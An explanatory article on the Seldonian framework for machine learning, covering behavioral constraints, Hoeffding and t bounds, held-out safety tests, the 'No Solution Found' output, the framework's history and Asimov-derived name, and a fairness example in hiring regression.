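# The Seldonian framework: behavioral constraints, candidate selection, safety tests and No Solution Found

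## Background: choosing a model from data and bounding an average from a sample

The Seldonian framework is a way of designing machine learning algorithms that let users name an undesirable behavior and limit the probability that the algorithm returns a model showing it. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) set out the framework. The usual Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two, chooses a model with one part and tests it with the other, and returns "No Solution Found" if the model fails the test. The design relies on a small amount of statistics about how algorithms choose models from data and how far a sample average can lie from the true average.

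### Learning as a search

At an abstract level almost all machine learning has the same goal, which Thomas and colleagues write as

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

Here Θ (capital theta) is the set of solutions the algorithm can return, θ is one of them, and the objective function f gives each solution a score. "Arg max" means the solution with the highest score, not the score itself. A solution can be the slope and intercept of a line, the weights of a neural network, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

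Suppose the task is to predict a number Y from a number X. A common objective is the negative of the mean squared error, f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²], where θ(X) is the prediction and E is the average over the whole population to which the model could apply. No algorithm can compute f(θ), because nobody has data on the whole population. Instead, the algorithm estimates it from m examples as f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and searches for the solution θ with the highest estimate. That solution is the best one for the sample, but it may not be a good one for the population.

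### A screening model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that uses test results to flag patients who may have a certain disease, so that a doctor can examine them. The model can miss an ill patient or raise a false alarm about a healthy one. The hospital will accept a model that misses at most 10% of ill patients, and among such models it wants the one with the lowest false alarm rate. The objective f(θ) is then the negative of the false alarm rate, and the limit on misses is a condition the model must meet. Thomas and colleagues use a similar example, a neural network that classifies tumors as benign or malignant and must have at most a 0.1% probability of calling a malignant tumor benign.

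Optimizing the objective alone would lead to a useless model that flags nobody. It would raise no false alarms and so get the best possible score, but it would miss every ill patient. The hospital could subtract a penalty for misses from the score, but somebody would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

The condition concerns the true miss rate, r(θ), the share of all the ill patients the hospital might ever screen that the model would miss. The hospital does not know this number for any model, but it can compute a measured miss rate, r̂(θ), from its records of past patients, using only those who were ill. If 5% of patients have the disease, the records of 1,000 people contain about 50 usable cases.

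### Why 6% in a sample does not prove a rate below 10%

Suppose a model misses 3 of those 50 ill patients, a measured rate of 6%. Its true miss rate could still be above the hospital's 10% limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would miss 3 or fewer patients in about 25% of samples of 50, and a model with a true rate of 12% would do so in about 13% of them.

A larger sample gives stronger evidence about the true rate. If the records hold 500 ill patients and the model misses 30, the measured rate is again 6%, but a model with a true rate of 10% would miss 30 or fewer in only about one sample in a thousand. The hospital needs a rule that uses both the measured rate and the sample size to draw a conclusion about the true rate.

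Statisticians state such rules in terms of random variables, which are quantities whose values depend on chance. Let Zᵢ equal 1 if the model misses the i-th ill patient in the sample and 0 if it flags that patient. Zᵢ is random because chance determines which patients enter the sample. The expected value of a random variable, written E[Z], is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 1 × r(θ) + 0 × (1 − r(θ)) = r(θ), so the true miss rate is an expected value. The measured miss rate is the sample mean, Z̄ = (Z₁ + … + Zₘ)/m. For a model fixed before the sample was collected, Z̄ is an unbiased estimate of r(θ), which means that its overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average over many samples.

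The rules also need the data to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that one patient's outcome gives no information about another's, so two records of the same person would violate it. Identical distribution means that every patient comes from the same population with the same probabilities. A sample from a geriatric ward would not be suitable for a model that the hospital plans to use on students. The i.i.d. condition applies only between data points, so it allows a patient's test results to be related to their illness.

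### Two upper bounds on an average

What the hospital needs is a one-sided upper bound. This is a number U, computed from the sample, for which

Pr(E[Z] ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

δ (delta) is the probability of failure that the hospital is willing to accept. The true miss rate is fixed, and only U changes from sample to sample. With δ = 0.05, U is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples. The bound is one-sided because only a miss rate that is too high matters to the hospital. A two-sided interval would use part of δ on the chance that its lower end is above the true rate, an error that does not harm the hospital.

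The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound of this kind in 1963:

U = Z̄ + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

Here a and b are the smallest and largest values that Z can take, and ln is the natural logarithm. The range b − a is 1 for misses, which are 0 or 1. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that the sample mean falls short of the expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²/(b − a)²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin added to the sample mean. The hospital needs four times as many ill patients to halve the margin, but lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 widens it by only about 24%.

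Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution, as long as the data are i.i.d. and their range is known. Requiring a known range can be an obstacle, for example when Z is a squared error with no natural maximum. A greater drawback is that the margin must be wide enough for the worst distribution in that range, so it is wider than necessary for most others. According to Thomas and colleagues, algorithms that rely on such bounds can need an impractical amount of data.

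The other common choice uses Student's t distribution, which William Gosset published under the name "Student" in 1908:

U = Z̄ + (s / √m) × t(1 − δ, m − 1).

In this formula s is the sample standard deviation, √(Σ(Zᵢ − Z̄)² / (m − 1)), which measures how much the values in the sample vary. The factor t(1 − δ, m − 1) is the number below which a share 1 − δ of the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom lies. For δ = 0.05 it is about 1.68 when m = 50 and approaches 1.645 as m grows. Because the margin depends on the variation in the sample, it is often much narrower than Hoeffding's. With a measured miss rate of 6% and δ = 0.05, the t margin for a large sample is about 0.39/√m and Hoeffding's is about 1.22/√m, so Hoeffding's bound needs about ten times as many patients to reach the same margin.

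In exchange, the t bound requires a stronger assumption. It holds exactly only if the sample mean has a normal distribution (a bell curve). Misses are 0 or 1, so their mean is never exactly normal. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many i.i.d. values is approximately normal for almost any distribution of the individual values. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts Amherst group behind the framework, calls the assumption reasonable when m is sufficiently large.

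The size of the t bound's error depends on the data, and rare events are the difficult case. Suppose that a model misses none of 50 ill patients. Every value is then 0, so the standard deviation and the t bound are also 0, which implies that the model never misses anyone. But a model with a true miss rate of 3% produces a sample without misses about 22% of the time. For that model the t bound fails in at least 22% of samples, although δ allows only 5%. Hoeffding's bound for the same sample is about 17%, which is too cautious to be useful, but it fails in at most 5% of samples.

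Researchers have often used the t bound even though it is approximate. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), a paper on improving decision policies from recorded data, reports that a bound that does not assume normality gave very conservative solutions, and it uses the t bound in all its experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the framework to language models, also tests its models with the t bound and gives Hoeffding's bound as an alternative for bounded quantities.

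### Several bounds at once

By Boole's inequality (the union bound), the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So if two upper bounds each fail with probability at most δ/2, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ.

In UMass Amherst's *Simple Problem*, another tutorial from the same group, an algorithm has to keep its mean squared error below 2.0 and above 1.25, each with probability at least 0.9. Each requirement can fail with probability at most 0.1, so both hold together with probability at least 0.8.

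### Testing a model on the data that chose it

Both bounds apply to a model chosen before the sample is drawn. A learning algorithm instead uses the sample to choose the model, so the average it measures for that model on the same sample tends to be too low.

Suppose 20 screening models each have a true miss rate of 12%, and all are tested on the same 50 ill patients. Any one model has a 13% chance of a measured miss rate of 6% or less. If the models make their mistakes independently, there is about a 94% chance that at least one does this well. An algorithm that returns the model with the lowest measured rate will therefore nearly always return one that looks comfortably safe, even though all 20 are unacceptable. Real candidates are more alike than this, which weakens the effect, but a search through the weights of a neural network compares far more than 20 models.

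In general, when an algorithm chooses the model with the lowest measured miss rate in a sample, that measured rate is, on average, at or below the model's true rate. Let A be the chosen model and B the model with the lowest true miss rate. A's measured rate cannot be higher than B's, because the algorithm chose A for having the lowest. B does not depend on the sample, so its measured rate equals its true rate on average over many samples. That true rate cannot be higher than A's, because B has the lowest true rate.

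The hospital's algorithm instead looks for the fewest false alarms among the models with a measured miss rate of at most 10%. This also introduces bias, because a model with a true miss rate of 12% can get onto that list only when its measured rate happens to be lower than its true rate.

Replacing the measured rate with an upper bound does not remove the problem. The bound fails for any one model with probability at most δ, but the algorithm may choose a model for which it failed. By Boole's inequality, the probability that the bound fails for at least one of k models can be as large as kδ. With δ = 0.05 and 20 models, this limit is 1, so there is no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues give the general limit as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of possible solutions. Chittepu and colleagues call this the multiple comparisons problem, in which repeated evaluations on one data set lead to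 overconfidence.

It can cause harm when data are scarce. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the *Science* report, point out that an algorithm that penalizes discrimination may select a model that shows no discrimination on the available data but discriminates heavily against new people.

The hospital can avoid this problem by testing the model on patients whose data were not used to choose it. For those patients the model is fixed in advance, so the values Z₁, …, Zₘ are i.i.d. again and Hoeffding's bound applies, no matter how the algorithm chose the model. The t bound also applies, to the extent that its normality assumption holds. The drawback is that the test uses fewer patients. If the hospital sets aside half of its ill patients for the test, Hoeffding's margin is about 41% wider than it would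 be with all of them.

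## Hari Seldon, and where the framework came from

The Seldonian framework is named after Hari Seldon, a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, a book of five linked stories that Gnome Press published in 1951. The oldest of the stories dates from 1942. The framework builds on an old idea in statistics, testing a model on data that played no part in choosing it.

### Seldon and psychohistory

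Seldon lives in the last centuries of a Galactic Empire and invents psychohistory, a mathematical science that predicts how large populations behave but not what one person will do. Asimov compared it to the physics of gases, where physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without being able to follow a single molecule. Seldon's equations show that the Empire will collapse and that up to 30,000 years of chaos will follow. He cannot stop the collapse, but he works out that a colony in the right place could shorten the chaos to about a thousand years. The authorities put him on trial for his predictions and exile his followers to the remote planet Terminus, where he wanted them to go, and after that he appears only in recordings.

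Psychohistory works under two conditions. The population must be large enough for statistics to apply, and its members must not know the predictions, because they would then behave differently. A later novel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), adds a third, that humans are the only intelligent species involved.

### The authors' reason for the name

In the supplement to their 2019 report, Thomas and colleagues say the name is an homage to Seldon, for two reasons. In Seldon's fictional universe, they write, Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics could not control robots because the Laws made no allowance for probability. Seldon also solved what they describe as a machine learning problem, which would probably have needed probabilistic constraints.

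Under the Three Laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey humans unless an order conflicts with that rule, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other rules. None of the Laws mentions probability. In the 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues noted that the Laws were non-probabilistic and that they had failed, but did not connect the two. In the 2019 version, they wrote that the Laws failed because they were non-probabilistic. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues repeat this explanation in *Seldonian Toolkit*, a paper on the group's software.

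The 2019 supplement describes a user who wants a robot controlled by a neural network to obey the First Law. The user cannot restrict the search to harmless networks, because nobody knows in advance which networks are harmless. Penalizing harm does not solve the problem either, because an algorithm with limited data may return a suboptimal network that harms someone. There may also be no network that is harmless in every environment the robot could meet. The hospital cannot be certain either, since no sample of patients can prove that a model's true miss rate is below 10%. A usable requirement therefore has to allow some probability of failure, and the user has to be able to choose that probability.

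### How well the name fits

The 1951 book that Thomas and colleagues cite has no robots in it. Asimov wrote his robot and Foundation stories as separate series and joined them only in the 1980s, in novels such as *Foundation's Edge* (1982) and *Robots and Empire* (1985), so Seldon did not originally share a universe with the Three Laws. Asimov admitted in a note to *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) that he had not planned the books to be consistent.

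Asimov's robot stories give mixed support to the case for adding probability to the Laws. In "Runaround" (1942), the story that introduced the Laws, a robot runs in circles because a casually worded order and a danger to itself pull it in opposite directions with equal strength. The problem is a conflict between two Laws, which a probability would not obviously fix. "Little Lost Robot" (1947) is a better example. Researchers work near radiation that is harmless for short periods, but their robots cannot tolerate even a small risk to a human and keep rushing in to rescue them. The robots' requirement fails because it has no tolerance and no δ.

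The novels of the 1980s come closest to the authors' account, because in them a rule that robots cannot apply with certainty leads to a statistical science. In *Robots and Empire*, the robot Giskard acts on a new law that places humanity above any single person. He cannot be certain that his action will benefit humanity, and the doubt destroys his brain. In *Prelude to Foundation*, another robot, Daneel, needs a way to judge what is good for humanity as a whole, so he steers Seldon towards psychohistory.

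Thomas went further in *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, UMass Amherst's announcement of the report. He said the Empire is collapsing partly because the Laws require certainty, which leaves robots paralyzed with indecision. That explanation is hard to find in the books. Seldon blames bureaucracy, rigid social classes and a loss of curiosity, and by his time most people think robots are a legend.

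The second reason for the name also gives Seldon too much credit. Asimov never shows him choosing a model from data while limiting the chance of a bad choice, and psychohistory has nothing like "No Solution Found". Psychohistory and the framework do both rely on large numbers. Seldon needs a galaxy of people for the same reason that the hospital learns more from 500 ill patients than from 50.

They also share a weakness, because both depend on assumptions that can stop being true. In *Foundation and Empire* (1952), a mutant known as the Mule, who can change people's emotions, conquers the Foundation that Seldon's followers built. Seldon's recording plays on schedule but describes a civil war that is not happening. A scholar in the story realizes that Seldon assumed human reactions would stay the same, and the Mule made that assumption false. The hospital's bound depends on a similar assumption,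 that future patients come from the same population as the sample. If the population changes, the conclusion can be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

### The 2015 algorithm: a floor under performance

The research began with a commercial problem. A company may have a policy in use, such as a rule for choosing which advertisement each website visitor sees, and records of how it performed. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves policies from rewards, can propose a new policy, but most of its algorithms give no assurance that the new one is better. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) presented an algorithm that gives this assurance in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Thomas was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his coauthors worked at Adobe Research.

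Their data are trajectories, each a record of the situations, actions and rewards in one run of a policy. The return R of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The performance ρ(π) of a policy π is its expected return. The user chooses a floor ρ₋ and a probability δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with performance below ρ₋ must be at most δ. In the experiments the floor was an estimate of the existing policy's performance, so the requirement was to avoid making performance worse.

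The records come from the old policy, and the question concerns a new one. The algorithm handles this with importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each trajectory by a weight:

w = Π πₑ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ), over all steps t.

Here π_b is the policy that produced the data, πₑ is the policy being evaluated, and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in situation s. Suppose the old policy shows each of two advertisements half the time and the new one shows the first of them 80% of the time. A visit where the old policy showed the first advertisement gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a visit where it showed the second gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance.

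The weights multiply over the steps, so they can become very large. Ten steps at 1.6 each give a weight of about 110. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of the data, so a range of 110 instead of 1 would make the bound useless for any realistic sample. The algorithm therefore uses a bound that replaces every value above a cutoff c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the true one. The algorithm chooses c with one twentieth of the sample and computes the bound with the rest.

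They compared this bound with two approximate ones, Student's t and the bootstrap, which estimates how much an average varies by drawing many new samples from the existing one. In a simulation with skewed data and δ = 0.05, the exact bound never failed in 100,000 trials at any sample size, so it was much too cautious. The t bound was also cautious for small samples, but its failure rate approached the 5% limit as they grew. The bootstrap's failure rate stayed near 5% throughout. The t bound failed too often in the hospital example because the hospital needs an upper bound on a quantity with rare high values, whereas the 2015 algorithm needs a lower bound on one.

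The algorithm puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy and the test set to compute a lower bound on that policy's performance. It returns the policy if the bound is at least ρ₋, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The main parts of the Seldonian design were therefore in place in 2015, though some had different names.

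| 2015 paper | Seldonian framework |
|---|---|
| Performance floor ρ₋ | Constraint function g, chosen by the user |
| Training set and test set | Candidate data and safety data |
| Candidate policy | Candidate solution |
| Safe algorithm | Seldonian algorithm |
| Semi-safe algorithm (relies on a false but reasonable assumption) | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm |
| No Solution Found | No Solution Found |

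The Daedalus algorithm repeats this procedure in a loop, running the best policy found so far, collecting more data and testing a new candidate. It is named after the mythical inventor who told his son Icarus to be careful. The guarantee covers each round separately. Over k rounds, Boole's inequality guarantees only that the probability of at least one bad policy is at most kδ (the paper prints 2δ, which is correct only for two rounds).

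They also proposed a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps using old test data in later rounds. Later candidates then depend slightly on the data used to test them, so even with the exact bound, the strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. They preferred this variant because its test set keeps growing, and they expected the exact bound's excess caution to outweigh the small bias from this dependence.

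The experiments tested Daedalus2 on two standard problems (a small grid world and driving a weak car up a hill) and on a marketing problem with data from a Fortune 20 company. With the bootstrap, it found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. It accepted a policy below the floor less than 0.6% of the time in the car problem and never in the other two. The marketing result is weak evidence because it comes from only 10 trials. A method that failed in 5% of trials would have no failures in 10 trials about 60% of the time.

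Thomas and colleagues also warned that the method must assume the future will resemble the past. Where the environment does not fit their mathematical model, the guarantees are only approximate. They mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

### From one constraint to many

In the later terminology, the 2015 algorithm has one behavioral constraint, with g(θ) = ρ₋ − ρ(θ), which is positive exactly when performance is below the floor. Thomas and colleagues describe such methods as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms that define undesirable behavior only as a decrease in the primary objective.

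The restriction matters when a policy can perform well and still cause harm. Their example is insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, where the objective is to keep blood sugar near its ideal level. A new policy could do this better on most days but cause more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, and it would pass a test of the objective alone. Subtracting a penalty for these episodes from the objective has the same drawback as the hospital's penalty for missed patients. The floor would also apply only to the combined score, so a policy could offset additional dangerous episodes with better control the rest of the time.

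The framework separates the constraint from the objective. Users can choose measures of undesirable behavior from a class the designer supports, and each measure has its own δ. The framework covers regression (predicting numbers), classification (predicting categories) and reinforcement learning.

The stated goal changed too. In 2015 it was to find the best policy among the "safe" ones, meaning those that the data supported with confidence 1 − δ. The authors noted that "safe" described their belief about a policy, not the policy itself. The 2019 supplement rejects goals of this form, partly because the set of solutions that the data support varies from sample to sample and partly because of the multiple comparisons problem. The 2015 algorithm avoided that problem in practice because it tested only one policy on held-out data. The Seldonian optimization problem makes the protection part of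 the goal, which is to find the best algorithm among those that rarely return an unacceptable solution.

### From submission to publication

The *Science* report was submitted on November 11, 2016, resubmitted on August 31, 2017 and published on November 22, 2019. The preprint appeared in August 2017 with four authors, Philip Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Andrew Barto and Emma Brunskill, and presented a regression algorithm and a reinforcement learning algorithm. The final report added a classification algorithm, which was tested with five definitions of fairness and compared with two existing methods for fair classification. It also added two authors, Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun, who worked on those experiments.

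According to the report, Thomas conceived the idea with early guidance from Barto, who co-wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook with Richard Sutton. Thomas developed the formal framework with Brunskill, of Stanford University, and worked on the regression experiments with Castro da Silva, then at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. The other authors were at UMass Amherst. The report thanks Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh for their guidance on the policy improvement algorithms that "initiated this line of research". Adobe helped fund the work.

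The group later extended the framework to other settings, which UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* lists up to 2022. A December 2019 paper covers contextual bandits, a simpler form of reinforcement learning in which each decision stands alone, with loan approval and the prediction of reoffending as examples. An April 2022 paper covers models that will be used on a population whose demographics differ from those in the training data. An August 2022 paper gives a machine-checked proof of some of the safety components in Seldonian reinforcement learning.

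## Behavioral constraints: the function g and the probability δ

To set a behavioral constraint, the user chooses a function g and a probability δ. The function g gives each solution θ a number that measures undesirable behavior, scaled so that values above 0 are unacceptable. The probability δ is the largest chance the user will accept of the algorithm returning a solution with g(θ) above 0. For the hospital, g(θ) = r(θ) − 0.10, the true miss rate minus the 10% limit. A model that misses 7% of ill patients has g = −0.03 and is acceptable, while a model that misses 12% has g = 0.02 and is not.

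### The Seldonian optimization problem

Thomas and colleagues build these constraints into the Seldonian optimization problem:

arg max f(a), over all a in 𝒜,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ, for each i from 1 to n.

D is the entire training data set, such as all the hospital's records of past patients. A learning algorithm a is a function that turns a data set into a solution, so a(D) is the model the hospital ends up with. 𝒜 is the set of algorithms under consideration, and n is the number of constraints. The objective f now scores algorithms instead of solutions. For the hospital, f(a) could be the negative of the average false alarm rate of the algorithm's models over all the data sets it might receive. The probability in the constraint is also over the random draw of D.

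Ordinary machine learning searches over solutions, but the Seldonian framework searches over algorithms, because a probability limit on a single solution adds nothing. Suppose the hospital required Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 0.95 of a model θ. The model's true miss rate is fixed, so this probability is 1 if the rate is at most 10% and 0 if it is higher. The requirement is therefore equivalent to a miss rate of at most 10%, which the hospital cannot enforce because it does not know which models qualify. The model that an algorithm returns does depend on chance, since other patient records would have led to another model, so a probability limit makes sense as a condition on the algorithm.

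Chance-constrained programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959, does put probabilities on solutions, through constraints of the form Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. Here W is a random circumstance, such as the environment a robot will meet. Most versions require the user to know the distribution of W, and variants that relax this requirement tend to need convex objectives or particular families of distributions. In their 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues separate the probability that a solution causes harm from the probability that an algorithm returns a solution with a high chance of causing harm. A Seldonian algorithm limits the second probability. The user can still put a solution's own chance of harm inside g, as the hospital does with its miss rate.

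Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so the framework requires a Seldonian algorithm to satisfy every constraint but only to try to maximize f.

### Three steps, and who does what

Designing an algorithm in this framework takes three steps:

1. **State the goal.** The designer writes down the Seldonian optimization problem, which means choosing f, 𝒜 and what the data will contain.
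2. **Define the interface.** The designer decides which constraint functions the algorithm will support and gives users a way to specify one. Users must be able to do this without knowing the distribution of the data or the value of g(θ) for any θ.
3. **Create the algorithm.** The designer builds an algorithm that satisfies the constraints for every g in the supported class and tries to do well on f.

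The user then supplies the data, one or more functions gᵢ and a δᵢ for each. Some designs also let the user choose the set of solutions or the primary objective. The steps don't require the designer to split the data or run a safety test. UMass Amherst's tutorial warns against calling the split-data design "the" Seldonian algorithm, because that design is only one way to carry out the third step.

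The division of labor is the main argument for the framework. With a standard algorithm, a user who wants to prevent some behavior has to adjust the objective or the set of solutions, which takes statistical skill to do well. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the group's overview of the framework, argues that doctors or hiring managers should not need this skill. When a system misbehaves, the group would ask how a better design could have let the user prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong. Hoag and colleagues add a third role, the software engineer, who builds the product but is usually not an expert in either the application or machine learning.

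In return, designers take on the harder job of making the guarantee hold for constraint functions that users have not yet chosen. But only the user can judge whether the data come from the population where the model will be used. Users of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm also depend on an assumption that is not exactly true, and they may not know what it is. Thomas and colleagues therefore say that designers should state such assumptions clearly.

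### Specifying g without knowing its value

The hospital can write g(θ) = r(θ) − 0.10 without knowing r(θ) for any model. The algorithm then needs a way to estimate g from data. In the regression algorithm, the user provides this as a sample statistic ĝ ("g-hat"), a rule that turns a solution and some data into numbers whose expected value is g(θ):

g(θ) = E[ĝ(θ, D)].

Before training any model, the hospital can define ĝ as 0.9 for each ill patient a model misses and −0.1 for each ill patient it flags. If the true miss rate is r, the expected value of ĝ is 0.9r − 0.1(1 − r) = r − 0.1, which is g. The model that missed 3 of 50 ill patients has an average ĝ of −0.04, the measured rate of 6% minus the limit of 10%.

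**Difference in mean prediction error between two groups.** Suppose a company predicts the aptitude Y of job applicants, who belong to group A or group B. Thomas and colleagues define the discrimination statistic

d(θ) = E[ŷ − Y | group A] − E[ŷ − Y | group B],

where ŷ is the prediction of model θ. If d(θ) is negative, the model underrates group A relative to group B. A model can give one group higher predictions on average and still have d(θ) = 0, as long as the group's actual aptitudes are higher by the same amount. The constraint function is g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, where the tolerance ε is the largest difference the user accepts.

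To estimate d(θ), the algorithm pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B and subtracts one prediction error from the other. If the model rates an applicant from A 0.5 too low and one from B 0.2 too high, the pair contributes −0.7. The average over pairs is an unbiased estimate of d(θ), but there are only as many pairs as applicants in the smaller group.

Averaging the absolute values of the pairs' differences would overestimate |d(θ)|, because even a model with d(θ) = 0 has many pairs with nonzero differences. Thomas and colleagues instead replace the constraint with two simpler ones, d(θ) − ε ≤ 0 and −d(θ) − ε ≤ 0, and give each a failure probability of δ/2.

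**No worse than the current policy.** In reinforcement learning, the user often wants a new policy θ that does not cause more harm than the current policy θ₀. Thomas and colleagues use

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ].

H is the history of one run of a policy, such as one day of insulin treatment, and r′ is a score that the user defines separately from the reward in the primary objective. The simplest choice is r′(H) = −1 if an undesirable outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. Then g(θ) is the probability of an undesirable outcome under the new policy minus its probability under the current one. If the current policy leads to low blood sugar on 4% of days and the new one on 3%, g = −0.01.

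A doctor who can recognize bad days in a blood sugar record can define r′ without knowing which insulin settings would cause more of them. The recorded days all come from the current policy, so the algorithm uses importance sampling to estimate the new policy's result. This g has no separate ε because the current policy sets the limit, so a poor current policy sets a poor limit.

Some measures, such as the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates, have no unbiased estimator ĝ. For these, the framework's classification algorithm computes confidence intervals for the separate rates and combines them into an interval for g. The algorithm's users can type a constraint as an expression, such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 to limit the difference in false negative rates. In Hoag and colleagues' software, users assemble such expressions from on-screen blocks and enter a δ for each.

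### The hiring regression

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the case for a tolerance with an artificial hiring problem for which they know the whole population. Applicants are split evenly between groups A and B. Aptitude is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Each applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus noise with standard deviation 1. The algorithm receives data on 1,000 past applicants and fits a straight line that predicts aptitude from the résumé score alone.

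They used least squares, the standard method, to fit a line to each of 10,000 training sets. On average, d(θ) was −0.67, a large difference when most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

More data would not help, because even with unlimited data the fitted line is ŷ = (2/3)x, where x is the résumé score. In group A the average score is 1, so the average prediction is 2/3, which is 1/3 below the average aptitude. In group B the average prediction is −2/3, which is 1/3 above the average aptitude. The average error in group A minus the average error in group B is −2/3.

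Minimizing squared error causes this. Because résumé scores are noisy, the best-fitting line pulls every prediction toward the overall average of 0, which lowers predictions for the group with higher aptitudes and raises them for the other.

A user would have trouble finding this cause because the usual causes are absent. The groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and the algorithm never sees which group an applicant belongs to. Thomas and colleagues also rule out the choice of a straight line as the cause, arguing that no other estimator has a lower squared error. The estimator with the lowest squared error for this mixture of two groups is actually slightly curved, but its difference is about −0.65, so their conclusion holds.

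Fitting a separate line to each group would solve the problem here. But the company would have to know each new applicant's group, which résumés usually do not state, and it would need enough data on both groups. In another artificial population, with training data on only five people per group, separate lines produced an average difference of 0.42.

### A tolerance or a penalty weight

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

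f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|.

MSE is the mean squared error, and the weight λ (lambda) determines how much the difference between groups counts against accuracy. Thomas and colleagues tried a range of weights, each on 1,000 new training sets, and found that the average difference fell to 0.1 at λ ≈ 4.9. A real user has only one training set and cannot run this experiment. Their 2017 version considers a user whose λ is wrong by a factor of two. With λ = 2.45 the difference would be well above 0.1, and with λ = 9.8 the predictions would be less accurate than necessary.

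The value 4.9 is doubtful. The caption of the same figure in the 2017 version gives 4.0. Minimizing the printed formula by hand gives a difference of ⅔(1 − λ) for weights λ up to 1, so a weight of about 0.85 should be enough. The code may have scaled the penalty differently from the printed formula. The discrepancy does not affect the argument that the right weight is hard to work out from what a user knows.

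λ is hard to interpret partly because of its unit. Squared error is in squared aptitude points and d(θ) is in aptitude points, so λ has to convert one into the other. If the company multiplied all its scores by 10, the squared error would grow by a factor of 100 and the difference by a factor of 10, so it would need a λ ten times as large to get the equivalent line. The effect of λ also depends on the data. On real student grades, a λ of 1.0 reduced the difference to −0.04 and a λ of 0.1 left it at −0.26. The tolerance ε is easier to interpret. With ε = 0.1, the average errors for the two groups may differ by at most a tenth of a point, whatever the data.

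A penalty also does not protect against unlucky samples, however large λ is. Even if a weight gives a difference of 0.1 on average, the difference will exceed 0.1 on many individual training sets.

These objections apply more to leaving λ to the user than to penalties themselves. Thomas and colleagues write that an algorithm would ideally set λ from the data and combine it with bounds that give confidence in the result. They would count such an algorithm as Seldonian.

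### What the tolerance leaves to judgment

A critic can reply that ε and δ also require judgment. A company can know the unit of ε and still not know how much difference between groups is acceptable. In their classification experiments, Thomas and colleagues used tolerances from 0.15 to 0.35 for four definitions of fairness and called the values illustrative. With a tolerance of 0.15, a model could predict high grades for 50% of men and 35% of women and still meet the constraint on equal rates of positive predictions.

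The user also has to choose the form of g, and the choice can change whether a model satisfies the constraint. Suppose a model has a false negative rate of 2% for men and 6% for women. It easily passes if the user requires the rates to differ by at most 0.1, but fails badly if the user requires them to be within 10% of each other, because one is three times the other.

The loss of accuracy from a strict tolerance is as hard to foresee as the effect of λ. In the hiring problem, reducing the difference to 0.1 raises the smallest possible squared error from 0.67 to about 0.91. With unlimited data, every λ between 0 and 1 in the printed formula gives the same line as some ε, so choosing ε also sets a trade-off between fairness and accuracy that the user doesn't see.

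A strict tolerance also needs more data. Halving ε requires at least four times as much, because the margin of the bound must also halve. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Seldonian algorithm based on Hoeffding's bound needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the version based on the t bound needed about 10,000. With ε = 0, neither could be expected to return a solution at any sample size, because the upper bound on |d(θ)| is practically always above 0.

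Some combinations of constraints are impossible to satisfy, even with unlimited data. Suppose the company wants both the average predictions and the average errors to be similar for the two groups. For any model, the difference in predictions minus the difference in errors equals the difference in actual aptitudes, which is 2. A model can therefore satisfy both constraints only if their tolerances add up to at least 2, so no model can meet a limit of 0.1 on both. Thomas and colleagues say that a Seldonian algorithm should then return "No Solution Found" with high probability.

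Choosing the tolerance ε still takes judgment, but mistakes in it are easier to notice than mistakes in a penalty weight. If the penalty is too weak, training still produces a model, and nothing in the output shows that the model is unfair. If ε is too strict, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". If ε is too loose, the algorithm returns a bad model, but ε is on record in a unit that lets other people challenge it.

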